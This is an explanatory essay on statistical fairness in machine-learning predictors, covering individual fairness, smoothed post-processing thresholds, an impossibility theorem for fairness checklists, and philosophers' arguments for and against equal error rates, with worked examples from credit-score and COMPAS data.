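Individual fairness requires a predictor to treat similar people similarly. Under the formal definition that Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave in 2012, two people's chances of a positive prediction may differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them, where distance measures how much they differ in relevant respects.

Choosing that similarity measure is the main difficulty. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of marital status, which matters a great deal for predicting whether someone has children but may matter little for other predictions. Group thresholds violate individual fairness if two people who differ only in race count as similar. Small and colleagues assume that such people are not similar, so their results concern only people within the same group.

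Randomised post-processing also conflicts with individual fairness within a group. The formal definition allows a coin toss to give two identical people different decisions, because both had the same chance, but it rules out the sudden change in that chance at each threshold.

Small and colleagues illustrate this with rescaled scores from the TransUnion credit data that Hardt and colleagues used. Under randomised thresholds, a white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance of a loan, while one with a score of 25 has a 50 per cent chance, although their risks of default are almost the same. An applicant with a score of 49.5 has the same chance as the one with 25, although the applicant with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default.

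Small and colleagues also identify another disparity between groups. Some Black applicants have a 97.2 per cent chance of a loan, but no white applicant has exactly that chance, and no Black applicant has a 50 per cent chance. They propose equalised individual odds, which requires any chance available in one group to be available at some score in every other group. This requirement is weak because the score needed for a given chance can differ between groups.

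### Replacing the coin toss with a curve

Small and colleagues solve this by making the chance of a positive prediction rise gradually between a group's two thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 40 and 60, and everyone between them originally had a 25 per cent chance. In the simplest version, the chance rises in a straight line from 0 at a score of 40 to 25 per cent at 55, then more steeply to 100 per cent at 60. The average chance over this range of scores is still 25 per cent, but people are not spread evenly across the range, so the method must still find thresholds and probabilities that equalise the error rates.

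For each of the four curve shapes tried on the credit data, the table shows the accuracy for Black applicants and the steepest rise in the chance of a loan, in percentage points per point of credit score.

| Method | Accuracy, Black applicants | Steepest rise: white | Steepest rise: Black | Steepest rise: Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 81.483% | Sudden jump | Sudden jump | Sudden jump |
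| Linear | 81.480% | 4.4 | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| Quadratic | 81.486% | 4.6 | 41.6 | 11.5 |
| Cubic | 81.487% | 9.1 | 33.8 | 26.5 |
| Fourth-order | 81.482% | 2.7 | 9.2 | 6.4 |

Smoothing barely reduced accuracy. The reported equalised-odds gap, which was 0.28 when each group had its most accurate threshold, fell below 0.0002 with every method. On COMPAS, with four groups defined by race and sex, it fell from 0.148 to below 0.0003. These gaps are far smaller than the sampling error in COMPAS, so they show how closely the curves fit these data rather than how equal the error rates would be for new people.

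The curves limit the sudden jumps but don't always make them small. With the quadratic curve, one extra point of credit score can raise a Black applicant's chance of a loan by up to about 42 percentage points. The fourth-order curve is gentler, but with some settings it gives some applicants a lower chance than others with lower scores.

The method also does not smooth decisions for the group with the lowest ROC curve (Hispanic applicants in the credit data and Black men in COMPAS), which keeps a single sharp threshold. Its members' chance of a positive decision is therefore either 0 or 1, while members of other groups can have any chance in between. This violates both individual fairness and equalised individual odds, although Small and colleagues say their solution satisfies both. Smoothing that group's decisions too would generally worsen its error rates, and the other groups would have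 to match the worse rates.

Any sharp threshold has the same problem, including a single threshold for everyone. Some randomness near the cut-off therefore fits a strict form of individual fairness better.

### Why no finite checklist can certify fairness

Matsui Smola and Smola's main result, the Pokémon theorem, is that if the distribution of people's features differs between two groups, a model that meets every fairness criterion on a finite list will fail some other criterion. The theorem is named after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all". It implies that an institution cannot guarantee that a model is fair by choosing a list of compatible criteria. Unlike the earlier impossibility results, the theorem applies even when base rates are equal.

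In the theorem, a criterion is a comparison of averages. Demographic parity, for example, compares the average of a quantity that is 1 for people the model selects and 0 for everyone else. Groups can have the same average and still differ in other ways. Suppose a third of group a are aged 30, a third 40 and a third 50, while half of group b are 30 and half are 50. The average age is 40 in both groups, but the share of 40-year-olds differs. Also comparing that share would expose the difference, but with more possible ages, other differences could remain.

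The general proof represents the difference between the groups as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. Each criterion measures how far the vector extends in one direction. If every criterion on the list holds, the vector is at right angles to all those directions. But the groups differ, so the vector has nonzero length, and a new criterion that measures in the vector's own direction will fail.

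The theorem has less bearing on fairness than its name suggests, because the criterion that fails need not involve the model's decisions. In the Adult data, the criterion that best distinguished men from women correlated most closely with hours worked, and in COMPAS the corresponding feature was age. A difference in working hours or age does not show that a model treats anyone unfairly, and Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that the importance of such a difference depends on the application.

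The theorem also leaves it possible to check equalised odds. When predictions and outcomes are binary, a group's base rate, TPR and FPR determine the proportions in its confusion matrix. Comparing TPR and FPR across groups is therefore enough to check equalised odds, and adding the base rate is enough to check every other oblivious criterion. For a ten-point score such as COMPAS, comparing groups at nine thresholds for each outcome is enough to check separation. An infinite list is needed only when scores or features can take infinitely many values.

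Matsui Smola and Smola also measured how many criteria it takes to capture the differences between groups. When they chose the most informative criteria for each dataset, 2 were enough to capture all but 10 per cent of the measured difference in COMPAS, compared with 12 in Adult and 30 in Californian census data. But these criteria were statistical patterns across many features rather than standards such as equal error rates.

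More familiar comparisons, such as those of averages, can miss real differences between groups. When Matsui Smola and Smola reweighted the data so that the average of every feature matched, a statistical test could still distinguish the groups in all three datasets. They recommend choosing fairness criteria to suit the people a model affects. They think courts may have the most reason to equalise error rates, and employers to equalise selection rates.

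## Whether unequal error rates are unfair

A lender or court that cannot satisfy every fairness criterion at once needs a reason to prioritise equal error rates. The computer scientists who proposed equalised odds gave a moral argument for it. Critics, many of them philosophers, reply that error rates can differ between groups without anyone being treated unfairly. Both sides accept the impossibility theorems and disagree mainly about what two people must have in common before fairness requires treating them alike.

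### The case for equal error rates

The argument has four steps:

1. Fairness requires like treatment for people who are alike in the respect that matters to the decision.
2. When a decision depends on predicting an outcome, the outcome is the respect that matters. Two applicants who would both repay a loan are alike, whatever their groups.
3. Errors impose burdens. Someone who would have repaid goes without a loan, or someone who would have committed no crime goes to jail. If such errors are more common in one group, people with the same claim to good treatment run different risks of being denied it.
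4. The decision maker chooses the data and the model, so the decision maker should pay for poor prediction, rather than the people it misjudges.

Elzayn and Goldin describe the idea behind steps 1 and 2 as horizontal equity. They add that this kind of unfairness comes in degrees, so a gap of 20 percentage points is worse than a gap of two. This is a reason to measure the size of a violation rather than give a verdict of fair or unfair.

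Step 4 is Hardt and colleagues' incentive argument for equalised odds, which is that a lender has a reason to improve poor predictions for one group if those predictions make it lose business in every group.

Both sides accept step 1, but it doesn't settle the dispute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out, the maxim of treating like cases alike can support either side in the COMPAS controversy. Most critics of equal error rates reject step 2 because they think people are alike when they have the same risk, as far as anyone can tell at the time of the decision.

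### Infra-marginality

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, defend a single risk threshold for everyone. Suppose detaining a defendant costs society c and preventing a violent crime is worth b. Detaining someone whose risk is r is worthwhile if r × b is at least c, so the threshold is c/b. If preventing a crime is worth four times the cost of a detention, the threshold is 25 per cent. As long as the costs and benefits are the same for everyone, this threshold gives the best decision in each case, whatever the person's group.

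Error rates will usually still differ, as they did for the lender who knew each applicant's chance of repaying. Suppose again that everyone's risk is either 0.8 or 0.2, the decision maker knows it exactly, and the threshold is 0.5. Here, half of group A and a fifth of group B have the higher risk. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.8, all flagged | 500 | 200 |
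| Positive outcomes among them | 400 | 160 |
| Risk of 0.2, none flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Positive outcomes among them | 100 | 160 |
| True positive rate | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/320 = 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/680 = 0.06 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The max-norm violation is 0.30, although two people with the same risk always receive the same decision. The TPR is lower in group B because half of its positive outcomes occur among low-risk people, whom nobody had reason to flag. The FPR is higher in group A because more of its members are high-risk, and a fifth of high-risk people have a negative outcome.

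Error rates can differ between groups even when a rule holds everyone to the same standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold, and such a rule treats people at the margin alike, but error rates also depend on how many people in each group are far from it.

Equalising the error rates would mean abandoning that standard. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best predictor that satisfies equalised odds has a TPR of 0.54 and an FPR of 0.14 in both groups. It leaves about 162 people in group A unflagged despite their 80 per cent risk, and flags about 65 people in group B whose risk is 20 per cent. The total number of errors rises from 400 to 536.

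Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same problem in the Broward County data, where 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Starting from a threshold of 25 per cent, they calculated that the best way to equalise FPRs would be to detain white defendants at a risk of 17 per cent and Black defendants at 31 per cent. (The paper gives these figures the other way round, but it also says the white threshold would be too strict, which only makes sense if that threshold is lower.) White defendants would then be jailed at lower risks than before, and if violent crime mostly harms the offender's own community, Black communities would also suffer from the more lenient threshold.

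This is a strong objection to treating every gap as an injustice, but it depends on what "risk" means. Corbett-Davies and Goel define true risk as the probability of the outcome given a person's observable features. True risk therefore depends on what the decision maker has recorded. In the example, 160 of the 800 low-risk people in group B have a positive outcome. If one more question on a form would have identified most of them, the low TPR is partly due to the decision maker's ignorance, which is the subject of step 4.

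### Whether parity encourages better prediction

Corbett-Davies and Goel also reject the incentive argument, because a higher FPR need not mean that the data about a group are poor. In their estimates of violent risk, the area under the ROC curve was 0.76 for Black and 0.75 for white defendants, although the FPR was much higher for Black defendants.

They also showed that a decision maker could equalise the FPRs by discarding information. They merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into progressively larger sets and gave everyone in a set its average risk. As the scores moved towards the average, fewer people exceeded the 25 per cent threshold and the FPR fell. By the time it matched the white rate, the AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance, so luck, more than risk, determined which Black defendants were still detained.

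That is a serious problem for a rule that equalises only FPRs. Equalised odds is harder to satisfy this way, because merging people also lowers the TPR. If the AUC is 0.57 in one group and 0.75 in the other, equal FPRs would almost certainly leave a large gap in TPR.

The incentive argument has other difficulties. Parity puts only part of the burden on the decision maker, since reliable borrowers also lost some loans in the credit-score study. A court has no profit to lose, so defendants and victims of crime suffer most of the harm from its errors. The incentive also works only where better prediction is possible. If an outcome depends partly on chance, some of the gap may remain however much the decision maker spends.

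### Long's argument against equal false positive rates

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that a higher false positive rate gives nobody grounds for complaint. He imagines a teacher who grades papers from two class sections. Each paper deserves an A or a B, but the teacher sometimes gives the wrong grade. A false positive is a B given to a paper that deserved an A.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
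|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given wrongly | 2 | 4 |
| Share of Bs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 2/20 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A but got a B. He complains that deserving students in his section were four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, since the teacher would have graded his paper in the same way. The argument then runs:

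1. A higher false positive rate does not give a group's members a reason to prefer belonging to another group.
2. If a difference gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair to their group.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the difference does not make the procedure unfair to the group.

If Filbert imagines changing sections with the same paper, his grade stays the same. If all he knows is that he deserves an A, his risk of a wrong grade is 40 per cent in Section 2 and 10 per cent in Section 1. Long puts the risk at 20 per cent in both, but that is the chance that a B is wrong, not the chance that a student who deserves an A receives a B. The premise that Filbert has no reason to prefer Section 1 therefore assumes that the evidence about a person matters more than what the person deserves, which is the point in dispute.

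In the grading example, grades of B are equally reliable in both sections, but grades of A are correct 90 per cent of the time in Section 1 and only 60 per cent in Section 2. A single rubric could produce these figures only if more of the papers graded A in Section 2 were borderline. If so, Long is right that changing sections would not help Filbert. If not, the teacher may be grading the sections differently, and the unequal error rates would be a reason to check.

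Long responds to the view that deserving people should face equal odds. Suppose that 50 men and 100 women are known to be short enough for a caving trip, but 30 of these 150 people must stay behind. A fair lottery gives each of them a 20 per cent chance of exclusion. Long suggests that equal FPRs seem fair because they resemble this lottery, but an organiser who can only estimate people's heights cannot hold it. The organiser has to weigh the two possible errors for each person, and equalising the odds afterwards means using different thresholds for men and women.

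He also objects to what parity would require in other cases. Suppose a government gives cash to people with a high risk of rearrest, instead of jailing them. Black defendants still have a higher FPR, but a false positive now means receiving cash. Equalising the rates would mean denying cash to some Black defendants while giving it to white defendants with the same risk. A defender of equal error rates could answer that the burden now falls on people who are wrongly left out, so the TPRs should be equal instead. But with the recorded COMPAS rates, equalising the TPRs would also direct more of the money to white defendants. To avoid this result, the defender has to appeal to disadvantage as well as to similarity in outcome.

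Long accepts that a higher threshold for Black defendants may be fair if detention does more harm to them and their communities. This reason concerns the harm an error does, so it would apply whatever the base rates. A high FPR can add to that harm, because jailing many harmless people from the same community may do compounding damage.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness cannot require equal error rates. He imagines people who are randomly assigned to one of two rooms and randomly given coins, each labelled with its exact probability of landing heads. A predictor uses the label on each person's coin as that person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No predictor could do better, and this one does not use the room assignments.

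Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.75 | 0.60 |
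| Share predicted heads | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average score, people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, people whose coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The max-norm violation is 0.30 even though the base rates are equal. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, and the predictor violates every one except calibration within groups. He argues that the predictor is nevertheless perfectly fair, so the other ten cannot be necessary for fairness. The error rates differ because most coins in Room A are easy to predict while those in Room B are close to even, which is infra-marginality without a difference in base rates.

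Hedden also makes the argument with people instead of coins. He imagines taking real people, with whatever advantages and disadvantages they have, and assigning them to two rooms at random. A calibrated predictor of loan default could then have different error rates in the two rooms. How people came by their features might be unjust, but the predictor would not be unfair to anyone because of their room.

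### Replies to the coin argument

The logic is sound, since one fair predictor that violates a criterion shows that the criterion is not always necessary. Published replies mostly question whether a conclusion about rooms carries over to race or sex. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply by Hertweck, Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, who hold that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. One difference is that a coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin, while a tool such as COMPAS scores a defendant using the records of other people who resemble them.

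Other philosophers argue that a group's history matters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such views. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. Hedden's example does not count against this view, because nobody can improve on the labels and neither room is disadvantaged. David Gray Grant, who defends equalised odds as a requirement of fairness, points out that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. A reliable borrower from a poor neighbourhood, for example, may have no way to show that they differ from their neighbours, which Grant calls evidentiary unfairness.

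Hedden acknowledges that rooms, unlike races, are not a basis of oppression and do not affect people's features. This difference matters more than he allows for large gaps found in practice. If 40 people entered two rooms of 20 at random, they would split as in his table about once in 69 billion tries. This does not refute him, because he needs only one possible case. But random sorting practically never produces a gap of 0.30 between large social groups, so such a gap has a systematic cause, which may be unjust.

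His exemption for calibration is also open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu argued in 2025 that a score calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, will not be calibrated for every group a person belongs to unless it predicts perfectly. A score therefore does not simply "mean the same thing" for everyone. Equal error rates have the same limitation, so this limitation gives no reason to prefer calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

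As a compromise, Fabian Beigang proposes comparing only people who match in every respect except the protected attribute, an approach the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. In the infra-marginality example, matching each member of group B with someone in group A who has the same risk gives both matched groups a TPR of 0.50, an FPR of 0.06 and a PPV of 0.80. Equalised odds and predictive parity then both hold.

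It is hard to decide which features to match on. Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that some features are part of what it means to belong to a group. If society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, comparing only men and women with mathematics degrees removes part of the difference that an auditor may want to examine. Matching on income raises the same problem when comparing racial groups.

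The coins do show that fairness does not require equal error rates for every way of dividing people up. Anyone who defends equal error rates for race or sex must therefore explain what is special about those groups, and past injustice is the most plausible answer. But Hedden argues that the best remedy for injustice may lie outside the predictor. A city worried about how a congestion charge will affect poor drivers could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, a court might keep an accurate risk score and change what happens to people with high scores. He accepts that such remedies may be politically impossible, in which case changing the predictor may be the best option left.

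### Levelling down

A predictor can achieve parity by treating one group worse without treating anyone better, as in the post-processing example above. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell raise this levelling-down objection against much of the research on fair machine learning. The objection rests on the idea that equality seems to have little value if it benefits nobody. An egalitarian can reply that levelling down is better in one respect, even though it may be worse overall.

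In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023), an expanded version of the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues find that policies which satisfy popular fairness definitions are typically "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other policy would do better on every goal at once.

Moving towards parity is not always pure levelling down, and who gains depends on what happens to people who receive a positive prediction. These figures come from the infra-marginality example.

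| | Before equalising | After equalising |
|---|---|---|
| If positive means a loan: reliable borrowers approved, group A | 400 | 270 |
| If positive means a loan: reliable borrowers approved, group B | 160 | 173 |
| If positive means jail: harmless people jailed, group A | 100 | 68 |
| If positive means jail: harmless people jailed, group B | 40 | 92 |

In the loan example, 130 reliable borrowers in group A lose out so that 13 in group B can gain, which is close to levelling down. In the jail example, 32 harmless people in group A avoid detention while 52 in group B are newly detained. This transfers a burden from group A to group B, which someone might defend if group A already suffers more from imprisonment.

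The main alternative is levelling up, which means improving the rates of the group that does worst. A regulator could, for example, require a minimum TPR in every group. However, lowering a group's threshold to meet that minimum can raise its FPR sharply. Raising group B's TPR from 0.50 to 0.80 without new information would require flagging 480 of its 800 low-risk people, which would raise its FPR from 0.06 to 0.62.

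Better information avoids that trade-off, and it sometimes includes group membership. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A score that ignores sex therefore exaggerates women's risk, which is why Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) suggests using race to decide which other facts a model should consider. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not Black ones. She argues that American constitutional law does not forbid every such use of race.

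Levelling up also requires knowing which group is worse off, which is not always clear. COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, but it also missed more of the white defendants who went on to reoffend, as a share of each group's reoffenders. Someone has to decide which error matters more to determine which group is worse off.

### Error rates as a warning sign

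Several writers on both sides treat unequal error rates as evidence of possible unfairness rather than as unfair in themselves. Hellman, who develops this view most fully, argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how the judge should act. Error rates bear more directly on action because they reflect how a tool balances false positives against false negatives.

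Belief and action are not as separate as this suggests, because whether a score supports the same belief about both groups affects how fairly a judge acts on it. In Long's example, a score of 8 means an 80 per cent risk for white defendants but only 60 per cent for Black defendants. A judge who detains everyone with that score unknowingly holds Black defendants to a harsher standard.

Hellman focuses on the ratio of the FPR to the FNR. For COMPAS it is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the tool erred towards false alarms for Black defendants and towards missed cases for white defendants. This difference could mean that someone cared less about jailing harmless Black people than harmless white people. The tool might also rely on biased data or compound an earlier injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King reached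 a similar view in 2025. They hold that fairness requires equal care for each group and treat a difference in this ratio as prima facie evidence of unequal care.

The evidence is not conclusive, because the ratio also depends on base rates, as Hellman recognises. In the infra-marginality example, the ratio is 1 in group A and about 0.12 in group B, although the decision maker weighs errors the same way for everyone. The ratio can also be equal across groups whose error rates differ. If the FPR and FNR are both 0.10 in one group and both 0.40 in another, the ratio is 1 in each, but the max-norm violation is 0.30.

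Error rates are most useful as a warning of discrimination that calibration does not reveal. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that discriminates by basing its scores only on where applicants live. If Black and white residents of the same neighbourhood repay equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank still refuses creditworthy Black applicants who live in poor areas.

Suppose the bank approves anyone with at least a 70 per cent chance of repaying. In a rich neighbourhood 80 per cent of applicants repay, and in a poor one 50 per cent do. Of 1,000 white applicants, 800 live in the rich neighbourhood, compared with 200 of 1,000 Black applicants. Data on income would divide everyone into people with a 90 per cent chance of repaying and people with a 10 per cent chance.

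| | Neighbourhood only | With income |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, white applicants | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| TPR, Black applicants | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| FPR, white applicants | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| FPR, Black applicants | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Max-norm violation | 0.58 | 0.18 |

Both sets of scores are calibrated within groups, so checking calibration would not reveal the problem. The violation of 0.58 would reveal it, and falls to 0.18 when the bank uses income. The remaining gap is infra-marginal, because people with the same chance of repaying now receive the same decision. An auditor can therefore learn more from how a gap changes with better data than from its size alone.

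A falling error rate can also be misleading, because the figures can look fairer when police are treating a group worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that police start arresting more Black people for minor drug offences, and that courts release them because their risk of violence is low. If the courts had been wrongly detaining 200 of 1,000 harmless Black defendants, arresting and releasing another 1,000 harmless Black people would halve the FPR to 10 per cent.

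Some moral concerns remain even when an investigation finds that the data are accurate and that everyone was held to the same standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hellman argues that people have a reason not to carry an earlier injustice forward, though other reasons can outweigh it. If discrimination left a group poorer, a lender that accurately predicts more defaults in that group and refuses it more loans may make the original wrong worse. People may notice this harm because error rates are unequal, but equalising the rates would not necessarily repair it.

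Treating error rates only as a warning also weakens the incentive that Hardt and colleagues wanted to create. A lender that only has to report a gap loses nothing by leaving it unexplained. A regulator could preserve some of the incentive by requiring the lender to investigate any gap above a set tolerance, and to collect better data if doing so would reduce the gap at a reasonable cost.
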